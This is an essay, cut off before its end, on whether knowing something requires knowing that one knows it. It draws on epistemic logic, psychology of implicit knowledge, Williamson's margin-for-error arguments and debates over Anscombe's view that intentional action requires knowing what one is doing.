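# Acting skilfully without knowing that one knows: automatic skill, autopilot and the limits of self-report

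## What does it mean to know something without knowing that one knows it?

A person may have tied their shoelaces every morning for forty years, with bows that never come undone, and still be unable to say which loop goes over which. On one view, they do know which loop goes over which, since they get it right every day, but they don't know that they know it. Knowledge about one's own knowledge is called second-order knowledge. According to the KK principle (named after the K that logicians write for "knows"), anyone who knows something also knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it. If the person tying their shoelaces has knowledge without knowing that they have it, the principle looks false, though a defender can reply that they were in a position to know and never bothered to look.

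The question about the loops has a right answer, because the way the laces cross affects how well the knot holds. Daily-Diamond, Gregg and O'Reilly (2017), in *The roles of impact and inertia in the failure of a shoelace knot*, describe the common bow as two crossings, one close to the shoe and one on top of it. If the crossings go opposite ways (left over right, then right over left), the knot is strong and lies flat. If both go the same way, it is weak and twists as it tightens. They filmed a volunteer running on a treadmill. Her weak bow held for many strides, then came undone within one or two, while her strong bow stayed tied for the whole test. This was only one runner, but anyone whose bows stay tied for years has probably been crossing the laces the right way.

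Oliver O'Reilly, one of the three engineers, told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that looping the "bunny" knots the same way as the first crossing makes a weak bow, and switching the order makes a strong one. Someone who hears this rule and then checks her own shoes may well feel that she has learned something, but it is unclear whether she already knew it.

### Five things that "know" can mean

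The puzzle comes partly from the word "know", which everyday speech uses for at least five things that the person with the shoelaces might have.

1. Knowing a fact, for instance that the second crossing goes right over left. A fact is something a person can get right or wrong, and a sentence can state it.
2. Knowing how to do something, or know-how. Kish (2020), in *Brain Hitches Bows to Patterns*, quotes the psychologist Marcel Just calling knot-tying "the epitome of everyday procedural knowledge". Whether know-how is at bottom knowledge of facts is disputed territory in philosophy.
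3. Knowing what one is doing now. She knows that she is tying her shoes, and she does not find this out by watching her hands. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this practical knowledge.
4. Knowing that one knows, which is second-order knowledge.
5. Being able to say so.

Knowing a fact, acting on it, attending to what one is doing and being able to describe it are different things, and a person can have some without the others. An engineer who has read about knots may know which bow is stronger and still tie the weak one out of habit. Someone chatting on the telephone can know that she is tying her shoes without thinking about how the laces cross. A child can recite "left over right, right over left" without understanding what the words refer to, and a person who has lost the power of speech may still know that she knows how to tie a bow. So when somebody cannot say which loop goes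 over which, this plainly shows only that they cannot say it. Any conclusion about whether they know that they know it needs a further argument.

### States, events and what an agent can rule out

Logicians and economists have a model of knowledge that is simple enough to calculate with. Levin (2006), in *Knowledge and Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from very little. There is a set Ω of states, each a way things might be, and exactly one of them is the true one. An event is a set of states, so the event "it is raining" is the set of all states in which it rains. For each state ω there is a set P(ω) of states that the agent cannot rule out when ω is the true one. The agent knows an event E at ω if E holds in every state that she cannot rule out, that is, if P(ω) ⊆ E. Collecting all the states where this happens gives

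K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

K(E) is itself a set of states, and therefore an event ("she knows that E"), so we can apply K to it again. K(K(E)) is the set of states at which she knows that she knows E. The KK principle is then K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)) for every event E. Levin calls it the Axiom of Transparency, and many logicians call it positive introspection.

The formula can fail in a world of three states. Suppose the bow is tight in state 1, middling in state 2 and loose in state 3, and will last the day unless it is loose. When the wearer tugs it, she can tell tight from loose by feel, but not tight from middling or middling from loose.

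| True state | States she cannot rule out | Does she know {1,2}, that the bow will last? | Does she know that she knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tight) | 1, 2 | yes | no |
| 2 (middling) | 1, 2, 3 | no | no |
| 3 (loose) | 2, 3 | no | no |

In state 1, the only states she cannot rule out are in {1,2}, so she knows that the bow will last. In states 2 and 3 she cannot rule out that it is loose, so she does not know that it will last. Hence K({1,2}) = {1}. To know that she knows, she would have to rule out every state except 1. She cannot do that in any state, so K({1}) is the empty set. When the bow is tight, she knows that it will last but does not know that she knows, because for all she can tell the bow is only middling, in which case she would not know that it will last.

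In state 1 she cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2 she cannot rule out state 3, yet in state 1 she can rule out state 3. This means the relation "cannot rule out" is not what mathematicians call transitive. Positive introspection holds exactly when that relation is transitive, so it fails here. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) extends this standard result to a more general kind of model.

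Most work in economics avoids the problem by assuming a partition, which divides the states into separate cells so that the agent always knows which cell she is in but cannot tell apart the states within it. If the cells are {1,2} and {3}, she can tell state 3 from the other two but cannot tell state 1 from state 2. She knows {1,2} in exactly those two states, so K({1,2}) = {1,2}, and applying K again changes nothing. Levin proves that this holds for any event E under a partition. K(E) is a union of whole cells, and an agent always knows such a union when she is in it, so whenever she knows E she also knows that she knows it.

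The KK principle can hold without a partition. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, imagines that a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists would notice the rays and infer that the layer was decaying, but if there were no rays, they would not notice their absence. If the layer is decaying, the scientists know it, and know that they know it. If it is sound, they do not know whether it is decaying, and do not know that they do not know. They are aware of their knowledge but not of their ignorance, so the two kinds of awareness need separate evidence.

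Geanakoplos also shows that not knowing that one knows can cost money. Suppose three states, a, b and c, are equally likely. In a and c the agent can rule out nothing, and in b he can rule out a. He may take a bet that wins 3 in c and loses 2 in a or b. In a and c he averages over all three outcomes, gets a negative number, and declines. In b he averages a loss of 2 and a gain of 3, gets a positive number, and bets. So he bets only in b, where he always loses, and he would have done better if he could never rule out anything.

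He could have saved himself by reflecting. He can rule out a only when the state is b, so if he had noticed that he could rule out a, he would have known that the state was b. He would also have known this if he had noticed that he was betting, and Geanakoplos remarks that such an agent does not necessarily "know what he is doing". Similarly, if the wearer of the shoe could tell exactly which states she was able to rule out, she could work out exactly how tight the bow was, which she cannot learn from a tug. The example therefore depends on her having imperfect knowledge of her own information. Geanakoplos treats this as an error in processing information, but much of the philosophical dispute about the KK principle is over whether it is an error or simply a result of having limited senses.

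The model shows that knowledge without second-order knowledge is coherent, but it cannot show that any actual person has it. It also leaves out most of the five things and does not represent know-how or speech. Finally, it assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from what she knows, which is true of nobody.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Psychologists call knowledge explicit when a person can state it or recognise it as her own, and implicit when it shows in her performance but not in her reports. Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, treat this as a matter of degree. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" at someone very briefly. In the least explicit case, only the word's meaning becomes active in her mind. She is more likely to mention butter when asked to name milk products, but she does not represent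 that a word appeared. In a more explicit case, she represents it as a fact that the word in front of her is "butter". In the most explicit case, she represents that she *sees* that the word is "butter". Only this last case involves second-order knowledge, which on their theory is also what makes the seeing conscious.

Dienes and Perner speak of knowledge even at the bottom of the scale, as long as the person reliably responds correctly to the stimulus. Their example is a patient with blindsight, who has a blind region in the visual field but can reliably say whether a shape shown there is a square or a circle.

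Logicians and psychologists use "implicit" and "explicit" knowledge differently. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023), a paper in logic, defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness, where a person is unaware of something if it does not figure in her thinking at all. If her information settles that q is true but she is unaware of q, she knows q implicitly. Implicit knowledge in this sense obeys positive introspection by construction, so anyone who implicitly knows something also implicitly knows that she knows it, whereas psychologists apply the term to people who seem not to know that they know. The experiments on skill, perception and learning use the psychologists' sense.

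### From a missing report to missing knowledge

Many of those experiments use the same argument. People do well at a task that would be hard to do well without certain information, so the experimenter concludes that they know it. When she asks them about it, they deny knowing it or answer wrongly, so she concludes that they lacked second-order knowledge. By this argument, someone who ties shoelace bows that hold but cannot say how the loops go knows how they go without knowing that she knows.

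There are at least four other ways to explain why the report is missing.

She may have known and forgotten. Perhaps a parent taught her with spoken instructions, and she could have answered at five. Or perhaps she knew for half a second, as she passed the loop round, and had forgotten by the time she was asked. Drivers who get home with no memory of the road may likewise have been aware of it at the time. If forgetting is the explanation, people should answer better the sooner the experimenter asks.

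She may have answered cautiously. People differ in how strong the evidence must be before they will say "yes, I know", a threshold psychologists call the response criterion. Someone with a faint idea of how the loops go may prefer to say she has none. Dienes and Perner note that people are better at naming a flashed word when they are allowed to guess, as we would expect if they were otherwise being cautious. But Dienes and Perner think permission to guess lets people say whatever comes to mind, without representing that any word appeared. Both explanations fit the improvement, so experimenters need a measure of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy that does not depend on where they set the threshold.

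When someone cannot report what she knows, the experimenter may have asked the wrong question. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) showed people pairs of simple knots and asked which was stronger. The first experiment had 49 usable participants, who each completed 144 trials with photographs of four knots that look much alike but differ greatly in strength. People's choices did not follow the real order of strength, and they did no better with computer renderings, videos or diagrams of how the strands ran. In a fifth experiment, people correctly identified the differences in structure but still misjudged the strength. These people were looking at knots, not describing their own tying, but the lesson also applies to questions about skill, since someone who cannot say whether her shoelace bow is strong may know exactly how the laces run.

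Asking in a more helpful way can teach her the answer instead of revealing what she already knew. If we give her a lace and let her tie it slowly, she will probably answer correctly, but she may have learned the answer by watching her hands, as a stranger could. The same problem arises with typists who cannot say where the letters are.

Or she may never have had the knowledge in the relevant sense. *Tacit knowing* (2021) questions whether we are justified in calling a practical competence knowledge when its owner cannot explain it. Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, raises the same doubt about Dienes and Perner's account, arguing that it conflates two theories of knowledge and misses the link between knowledge and true reasoning. Something in the wearer's nervous system steers the lace over and not under, but it does not follow that she knows it goes over,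 just as she does not know how much glucose her liver has detected.

Dienes and Perner use the liver example in answering a related move. Some theorists hold that all mental states are conscious, and when an experiment seems to reveal an unconscious one, they can always reply that it was not mental. Dienes and Perner object that a claim that can always be defended this way explains nothing. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who withholds the word "knowledge" whenever a report fails. Anyone who does so needs to say what evidence other than a report would have justified the word. One candidate is wider use, such as whether she can tie the same bow on a parcel turned the other way round, or spot the mistake in a child's bow. If the competence disappears outside the one routine, it seems generous to call it knowledge of a fact.

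Each of the four explanations has to be tested separately against each kind of evidence, because an explanation that works for one kind may fail for another. Forgetting is a serious possibility for a driver at the end of a journey, but much less so for a typist whom an experimenter can interrupt mid-word.

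## Does knowing something guarantee knowing that one knows it?

If someone reflects as hard as she can and still doesn't discover that she knows which shoelace loop goes over which, the KK principle implies that she never knew it. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) traces a strong version of the principle to John Cook Wilson, the dominant Oxford philosopher of around 1900, who thought that all knowing includes an awareness that one is knowing. Timothy Williamson later held Cook Wilson's chair and became the principle's most influential critic.

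### Hintikka's strong concept of knowledge

The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended KK in 1962, in one of the first formal systems for reasoning about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument from the premise that knowledge requires conclusive evidence, meaning evidence that no further inquiry could give its holder a reason to stop believing. Suppose someone's evidence for p leaves open the possibility that she does not know p. Further inquiry could then, in principle, reveal that she does not know it, which would give her a reason to stop believing p, since nobody should believe what she does not know. Her evidence would then not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out the possibility that she does not know p, so it lets her know that she knows it.

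The step about what nobody should believe is disputable, since many sensible beliefs fall short of knowledge. Hintikka himself conceded in 1970 that his argument covers only a strong, idealised concept of knowledge, which he thought many philosophers used and ordinary speakers did not. He did not recommend the concept. He objected that its standard is unrealistically high and that evidence that makes further inquiry pointless is a "discussion stopper". By this standard, the person tying her shoes never knew how the loops go, because a slow-motion film of her own hands could give her a reason to change her mind.

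### Reliable processes, animals and small children

On Alvin Goldman's reliabilist theory, knowledge is roughly a true belief that comes from a reliable process, and the believer need not know anything about the process. For example, a woman with a good ear might name singers on the radio and nearly always be right, but never have checked her answers. According to the reliabilist, she knows who is singing. To know that she knows, she would also need some evidence that her ear is reliable, and she may have none.

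KK fits much better with theories on which people can tell by reflection whether their grounds are good enough. A reliabilist could preserve KK by also requiring the believer to know that the process behind her belief is reliable. But then the listener would no longer count as knowing who is singing, which is knowledge the theory was meant to explain.

Animals and small children seem to be simpler counterexamples. A dog may know that there is food in the cupboard, but it presumably has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot know that it knows. Hintikka could reply that this is knowledge only in the everyday sense. Others restrict the principle. *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows* (Tarnowski, 2026), for example, assumes adults who have the relevant concepts and can reflect. The restriction is reasonable because adults who cannot describe their own skill, unlike the dog,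 have the concept of knowledge.

### The examinee who was sure he knew no history

Colin Radford published a harder case in 1966, which Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel retell in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*. A student named Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, though he feels he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he does know some English history. Radford thought Jean had known the date all along, because he remembered it, but had not believed it.

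The standard response is that Jean does not clearly know the dates. Whether he knows them depends on where his answers come from. If he were picking years at random from the right century, his chance of getting one date right would be one in a hundred, and of getting two right, one in ten thousand. Many right answers point to memory. But he could remember the right answer without having anything much like knowledge of a fact. It would help to know whether Jean could use the date, for instance to work out that Elizabeth was dead by 1605. If "1603" comes to him only when someone asks the quiz question, he looks more like a person completing a half-remembered rhyme. He may also have a high response criterion, and call "guessing" what a bolder student would call "fairly sure".

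Most of the debate has been about whether Jean believes the date. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel put his case and four others to survey respondents, a majority said that the person knew, but only a minority said that the person believed. In the online discussion *knowing that p without believing that p*, they cite Gilbert Ryle, who took knowing to be a capacity to get things right and believing to be a tendency. On this view, someone could know something without believing it. Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that Jean does believe the date, in the sense of having a standing disposition, and that respondents agree when the question brings out this sense of "believe". These surveys are evidence about how people use "know" and "believe", but they cannot show whether Jean's memory amounts to knowledge.

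Who is right about belief matters little for KK. Anyone who grants that Jean knew the date must also grant that he did not know that he knew it, since he was certain that he didn't know the date. He could not have found out by reflecting either, because he needed somebody to mark his answers. The weaker version of KK says only that someone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. If Jean knew the date, even that version is false.

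### A morning that warms up by the millisecond

Williamson's argument does not rest on a verdict about Jean. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever someone is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. KK amounts to the claim that knowing is luminous. Williamson starts with feeling cold, which looks like a much better candidate. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, and she concentrates all morning on how cold she feels. She notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

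1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. (This is luminosity. She is attending closely, so she knows whatever she is in a position to know.)
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later. (This is the margin for error.)

She feels cold at dawn. By luminosity, she knows that she feels cold, so by the margin for error, she still feels cold a millisecond later. The same reasoning applies at each following millisecond. If dawn is at six, 21.6 million such steps lead to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon.

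Williamson keeps the margin for error and gives up luminosity because he accepts safety, the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose a woman stops feeling cold at some moment. A millisecond earlier she still felt cold and believed it, but she could not tell that moment from the next one, when the same belief would be false. Her belief was true by too narrow a margin to be knowledge, so she felt cold then without being in a position to know it. The argument should work for any condition that people can gain or lose gradually. Knowing something seems to be such a condition, so if the argument succeeds, the KK principle, that knowing something guarantees knowing that one knows it, is false.

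Critics have attacked the step from safety to the margin for error. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) argues that safety should apply to the belief and not just to the proposition believed. If someone guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438, the sum could not have come out differently, but he does not know it, because a slip in carrying could easily have left him believing 338. Suppose that a person's feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold are the same brain state. When the feeling stops, the belief stops with it, so there is no false belief a millisecond later. Weatherson admits that whether anyone's mind works like this is an open empirical question.

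The same gap appears without any theory about brain states. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, points out that safety rules out only false belief in similar situations, so it yields the margin for error only if she still believes that she feels cold a millisecond later. That cannot hold for every millisecond, or she would still believe it at noon. Williamson answers that a millisecond after the feeling stops, she is still almost as confident as before, and that this confidence is misplaced even if it is slightly too weak to be belief. Berker replies with an example in which her feeling falls from 50 to −50 "freezons", an imaginary unit of felt cold, over the morning, and her confidence falls in step from 1 to 0. If feeling cold takes more than 30 freezons and belief takes confidence above 0.8, she crosses both thresholds at the same instant. It seems wrong to call her beliefs unreliable when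 they follow her feelings perfectly.

Srinivasan answers that whether a belief is safe also depends on situations that never happen. A person's belief about her feeling may have stopped at exactly the right moment, but it could easily have lasted a little longer. On this view, the dispute depends partly on human psychology, in particular on whether our beliefs about our feelings can lag behind them.

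Neta and Rohrbaugh reject safety altogether. In their example, someone drinks pure water next to a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. They think the drinker knows that the water is pure, even though he could easily have been wrong. Berker finds such cases unconvincing because either it is unclear whether the person knows, or it is unclear whether the actual and imagined situations are similar enough.

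The replies about feelings do little to support KK. Perhaps nobody can feel cold without believing it, but people often believe that they know something when they do not. Weatherson grants that his reply does not save KK, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### What each further level of knowledge costs

A numerical example shows how KK might fail. Someone judges the height of a tree by eye, with a margin of error of 5 cm, so if the tree is *h* cm tall, she cannot rule out any height from *h* − 5 to *h* + 5. To know that the tree is at least 100 cm tall, she must rule out every height below 100, so *h* must be at least 105. To know that she knows this, she must rule out every height below 105, so *h* must be at least 110.

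| Claim | Smallest height at which it is true |
|---|---|
| The tree is at least 100 cm tall | 100 cm |
| She knows this | 105 cm |
| She knows that she knows it | 110 cm |
| She knows that she knows that she knows it | 115 cm |
| *n* levels of knowledge | 100 + 5*n* cm |

If the tree is 107 cm tall, she knows that it is at least 100 cm tall but does not know that she knows this. For all she can see, it might be 103 cm tall, in which case she would not know that it is at least 100 cm tall. Under the KK principle, if she knew this at all, she would also know that she knew it, know that she knew that, and so on without end, and no finite height is enough for that.

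The model is simple, and it assumes that she knows exactly how large her margin of error is. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson therefore asks whether KK could hold in a more realistic model. He imagines a clock face with one hand and no markings. In the simplest version, an observer cannot tell the hand's position from one a degree further round, wherever the hand is. If KK held, "cannot tell from" would have to be transitive, as in the model of states and events. Then she could not tell the position from one two degrees away, or three, or 180, and she would learn nothing by looking at the clock. KK and the symmetry of the clock could otherwise both hold only if she saw the hand's position exactly. Human eyesight is between these two extremes, so KK fails.

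A related argument uses only what the observer knows about his own eyesight. In *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, De Rizzo (2025) imagines a short-sighted Mr Magoo looking at a tree 666 inches tall. Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He also knows that if the tree were 2 inches tall, his eyesight would be too poor for him to know that it was not 1 inch tall. So he can work out that it is not 2 inches tall. After repeating this reasoning 665 times, he would know that the tree is not 666 inches tall, but it is. We must therefore give up either KK or the assumption that Magoo knows whatever follows from what he knows. Tarnowski finds this argument more convincing than the one about the cold morning, because it does not assume that our awareness of our own minds is as blurred as our eyesight.

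### How defenders of KK reply

Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend KK by treating knowledge as information that flows from the world to an observer when conditions are normal. Suppose that a glance at the tree puts someone in a visual state that, in normal conditions, only a tree between 105 and 115 cm tall would cause. If conditions are normal, she knows that the tree is at least 100 cm tall. She would know this in every normal situation in which she is in that state, so the state also carries the information that she knows it. She therefore needs nothing more to know that she knows.

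Williamson makes two objections. First, what is normal can change. Just after it became normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. So even if her state normally goes with a tall enough tree, it may not *normally* normally do so. Second, the defence assumes that she can tell exactly which state she is in. Her body carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she still has to measure it. People notice how a tree looks to them but not their blood pressure, so a defender could appeal to introspection. But whether introspection is exact enough is the original question.

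Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow look instead at how someone might come to believe that she knows. She can reason from "the tree is at least 100 cm tall" to "I know that the tree is at least 100 cm tall". If she knows the premise, the conclusion must be true. So, they argue, her knowledge is a safe basis for believing that she knows.

But she could easily have reasoned the same way without knowing. If the tree is 107 cm tall, she cannot tell it from one of 103 cm, where she might still believe that it is at least 100 cm tall and conclude, falsely, that she knows this. Das and Salow can say that this conclusion has a different basis, since it starts from mere belief. Williamson objects that the two bases need only be similar, not identical, for the false conclusion to count against safety. Tarnowski adds that a rule can always lead from a known premise to a true conclusion without giving knowledge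 of that conclusion. Adapted to the tree, his example would be the rule "if it is at least 100 cm tall, believe that it is at least 101". With a 5 cm margin, anyone who knows the premise is looking at a tree of at least 105 cm, so the conclusion is always true. But anyone who kept reasoning this way could come to believe that the tree was arbitrarily tall.

Defenders of KK can also appeal to how people talk. "The tree is at least 100 cm tall, but I don't know whether I know that it is" sounds very odd. KK can explain why if people should assert only what they know. A speaker who is entitled to assert the first half then knows it, and by KK she could find out by reflection that she knows it, so she should not be in doubt about whether she does.

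The tree example suggests another explanation of why the odd sentence sounds wrong. She knows without knowing that she knows when the height is at least 105 cm and below 110 cm. To know that she is in this situation, she would have to rule out every height from 110 cm up. She can do that only if the tree is shorter than 105 cm, and then she does not know that it is at least 100 cm tall. So the sentence can be true, but she can never know that it is, and should never assert it. This explanation depends on the fixed margin. In the earlier three-state shoelace example, someone whose bow is tight knows both that it will last and that she does not know whether she knows this. Anyone who thinks such cases are real needs another explanation. One possibility is that the question "do you know?" makes people check what they said against a higher standard, so the speaker seems to take back what she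 has just asserted.

### Knowing what one believes

Even if KK fails, people may still know what they *believe*. Tarnowski defends this combination, using an idea from Gareth Evans and Alex Byrne. To find out whether she believes that it will rain, a person asks whether it will rain, rather than looking inside herself. If her answer is yes, she concludes that she believes it. She can take this step only if she already believes that it will rain, so her conclusion is true even if the day turns out dry. If she had concluded that she *knew* it would rain, a dry day would have made her wrong.

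People have to examine their credentials to find out whether they know something. Tarnowski is inclined to say he knows that the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising took place in 1943, because someone trustworthy told him, he lives in Warsaw, he has read a good deal about the war and he is good at remembering dates. He is not inclined to say he knows it will rain in three days, because he has little faith in long-range forecasts. Someone else with the same facts about him could judge both questions just as well. If Tarnowski is right, a skilled person has no privileged access to whether she knows something, and her track record may be better evidence than anything she finds by reflection.

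De Rizzo reaches a similar division by applying Williamson's arguments to belief. If Magoo only believes at each step that the tree is not so many inches tall, he ends up believing that it is not 666 inches tall. This is false, but people can have false beliefs, so there is no contradiction. The argument from gradual change needs a further assumption, that people's confidence about their own beliefs fades slowly. De Rizzo thinks it may switch abruptly instead, as when someone suddenly recognises a man walking towards her and is at once sure that she believes it is him. He finds some support in experiments in which people's confidence follows their accuracy, though he admits that they cannot settle the matter. They measure how sure people are that they chose correctly, which is different from how sure they are that they have a belief.

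Jean's case is difficult for this view too. If he had asked himself whether Elizabeth died in 1603, he would have said he had no idea. So if Rose and Schaffer are right that he believed it all along, he did not know that he believed it, and he would not have found out by using Evans's method. Tarnowski can reply that believing something involves being ready to judge that it is so, but this would mean that Jean did not believe Elizabeth died in 1603.

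### Skill and the borderline of knowledge

Weatherson observes that the counterexamples Williamson's argument produces are always borderline cases. The woman on the cold morning fails to know that she feels cold only when she has nearly stopped feeling cold. The observer of the tree knows that it is at least 100 cm tall without knowing that she knows this only if it is between 105 and 110 cm tall. If it is 2 m tall, she has twenty levels of knowledge that it is at least 100 cm tall. Such failures need not be rare, because whatever the tree's height, there is some claim about it that she only just knows, such as that a 2 m tree is at least 195 cm tall. But there is always a weaker claim that she knows she knows.

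Someone whose bows have held for forty years is nowhere near such a borderline. There is no series of barely different positions between a loop that goes over and a loop that goes under, and her hands hardly ever get it wrong. If margins of error were the only obstacle to her knowing that she knows, she would know it. So if she cannot say which way the loops go, or denies that she knows, there must be another reason. She may be like Jean, with a memory that she does not recognise as knowledge, or her skill may never have involved knowing that fact. Williamson's argument, if it works, removes one general reason for thinking that she must know that she knows, but it gives no reason to think that skilled people in general do not know that they know.

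## Must a person acting intentionally know what they are doing?

The woman tying her shoes may not know how the loops go, or may not know that she knows, but she surely knows that she is tying her shoes. In *Intention*, a book from the late 1950s, Anscombe argued that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Suppose someone asks a man why he is sawing a plank, and he replies that he didn't know he was. We would begin to doubt that he was sawing it intentionally. If Anscombe is right, a person who uses a skill on purpose always knows at least what she is doing.

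A man sawing a plank has practical knowledge of what he is doing. He knows it without watching himself, as a stranger would have to, because he has decided to saw the plank and is carrying out his decision. Anscombe borrowed a phrase from Aquinas and called such knowledge "the cause of what it understands", and philosophers still disagree about what the phrase means. Stout (2018) discusses one of Anscombe's own problem cases, a person painting a wall yellow. It is hard to see how the painter could know she is painting it yellow without looking at the wall. Perhaps she already knows what she is doing and looks only to correct her work. But if somebody had filled the tin with green paint, she would be wrong about what she was doing and would have to look to find out.

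### One action under several descriptions

Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, describe a man called Don who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unwittingly alerts a prowler. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, Don performs one action with four descriptions, though others count at least four actions. Don illuminates the room intentionally but does not alert the prowler intentionally. Anscombe's thesis covers only the descriptions under which an action is intentional, so Don's ignorance of the prowler is not a counterexample to it.

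A woman typing a letter can know that she is writing to her sister without knowing which finger she has just moved. She intends to write the letter but has no intention about her left ring finger. Likewise, the person tying her shoes may intend to tie a bow without intending to pass one loop over the other. If so, her ignorance about the loops is compatible with Anscombe's thesis, and so is much automatic skill.

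If defenders of the thesis that people acting intentionally know what they are doing withdraw the word "intentional" whenever someone turns out not to know, no case could count against it. Anscombe's test for intentional action is whether the agent accepts the question "Why are you doing that?", but she builds knowledge into the test by allowing people to reject the question if they weren't aware of doing it. A fair counterexample would therefore be someone who aims at a result and controls it, but does not know that she is bringing it about.

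### The carbon copier

Davidson's example is a man writing on a stack of paper with carbon sheets between the pages, so that each stroke also marks the pages underneath. He presses hard because he intends to make ten legible copies. He does not know that he is succeeding, and has no confidence that he is. Davidson thinks that if all ten copies are coming out, the man is certainly making them intentionally.

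Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that Anscombe's thesis is about what someone *is doing*, not what he will have done. A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody stops it halfway. Normally, a copier who wanted ten copies and found that only seven had come out would write the page again to make the other three. He is making ten copies the whole time, and he knows it. If he has only one attempt, he doesn't know that he is making ten, but Thompson and Small deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile.

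Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, accepts what they say about the ordinary copier but not about the man with one attempt. Kirley thinks they confuse success that surprises the agent with success that is a fluke. Suppose someone wins a game unless a die lands on the number she named. She has a five in six chance, so winning would hardly surprise her, but it is still luck, and she does not win intentionally. A dancer with stage fright may be astonished to get a difficult move right, even though she learned it in practice and performs it intentionally. For Kirley, a success is a fluke when it does not come from know-how. The copier uses the same skill on ten sheets as he would on two or five, so he may be making the copies intentionally however much he doubts it.

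Kirley suspects Thompson and Small of assuming that anyone who knows how to do something is in a position to know that she knows how, which is the KK principle applied to know-how. As a counterexample, he describes a pianist named Michelle who has not practised for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*. She tries, and plays it all the way through. She already knew how to play it, but she had to play it to learn that she did.

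Kirley rejects the reply that Michelle at least knows, while she plays, that she knows how to play the part she has reached. Michelle might brace herself for a wrong chord and then hear that she has played the right one. A deaf pianist would have to wait for a friend to tell her, but could be playing just as skilfully. Knowing that one knows how to play a piece is useful for other things, such as deciding whether to demonstrate it to a pupil, but it does not explain why the pianist plays the right notes.

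Kirley's example is a convincing objection to the KK principle for know-how, but a weaker one to Anscombe, because Michelle knows that she is playing the piano and trying to get through the sonata. The copier case depends largely on how often he would succeed. If he got through ten sheets once in a thousand attempts, Small's comparison with the runner would be fair.

### A batter who fails nearly two times in three

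Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, replace the copier with people who have obvious control and a known rate of success. A baseball batter faces balls that often travel at 80 to 100 miles an hour, and he gets a hit if he sends the ball where the defenders cannot stop him from reaching at least first base. In 2003 Albert Pujols got 212 hits in 157 games. He succeeded in 35.9 per cent of his official attempts (a batting average of .359), compared with 26.3 per cent for the average major-league player. Shepherd and Carter think it clear that he got many of these hits intentionally, since practice and control explain why he did better than other players.

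Shepherd and Carter think that Pujols generally did not know, in the middle of a successful swing, that he was getting a hit, because in similar circumstances he failed nearly two times in three. His belief that he was getting one would therefore not be safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. But an action can be intentional even though it could easily have failed. It follows that Pujols got hits intentionally without knowing that he was getting them. Thompson's point about unfinished actions does not help much here, because someone copying a page can write it again, while a swing is over in a moment.

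The argument also applies if knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs instead of safety, because the necessary success rate is then presumably closer to 90 per cent than to 36. The argument does not require every success to be intentional. Pujols hit a home run in only 7.3 per cent of his attempts that year, and a professional golfer's odds against a hole-in-one are about 3,000 to 1. Shepherd and Carter are reluctant to call a hole-in-one intentional, but they need only cases where success is common enough to be intentional and too rare for knowledge.

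Kirley has doubts about the sports examples because a batter must commit himself without knowing what the pitcher will do. Kirley compares this to a chess player who remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate, but not which, and picks the right one at random. But golfers have no opponent interfering with the ball, and professionals sink about 30 per cent of their 12-foot putts, according to Shepherd and Carter. Another everyday example is a cook who tries to crack eggs without spilling any down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

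Carlotta Pavese has suggested that the agent need only know that she is *likely enough* to succeed. Shepherd and Carter object that a basketball player who makes half her shots might believe that her chance is only a quarter, and she can still make a shot intentionally despite this false belief. The objection is not quite decisive, since she may also have the true belief that her chance is at least one in five. But if knowing that is enough, Anscombe's thesis has become much weaker, because a player can know that she has some chance of scoring without knowing that she is scoring.

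A critic could still argue that Pujols intentionally swung the bat and tried for a hit, but did not intentionally *get* one. On that view, people do far fewer things intentionally than they think.

### How ordinary people judge such cases

Vekony and colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training accept that someone can act intentionally without knowing it. In their first study, 250 American adults each read one of five stories about a skilled shot. In one story, Andy makes 92 per cent of his free throws in basketball. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound, so he cannot see or hear the ball go in. Participants who read this story rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that Andy knew he was sinking the shot, that he was aware of sinking it, and that he sank it intentionally.

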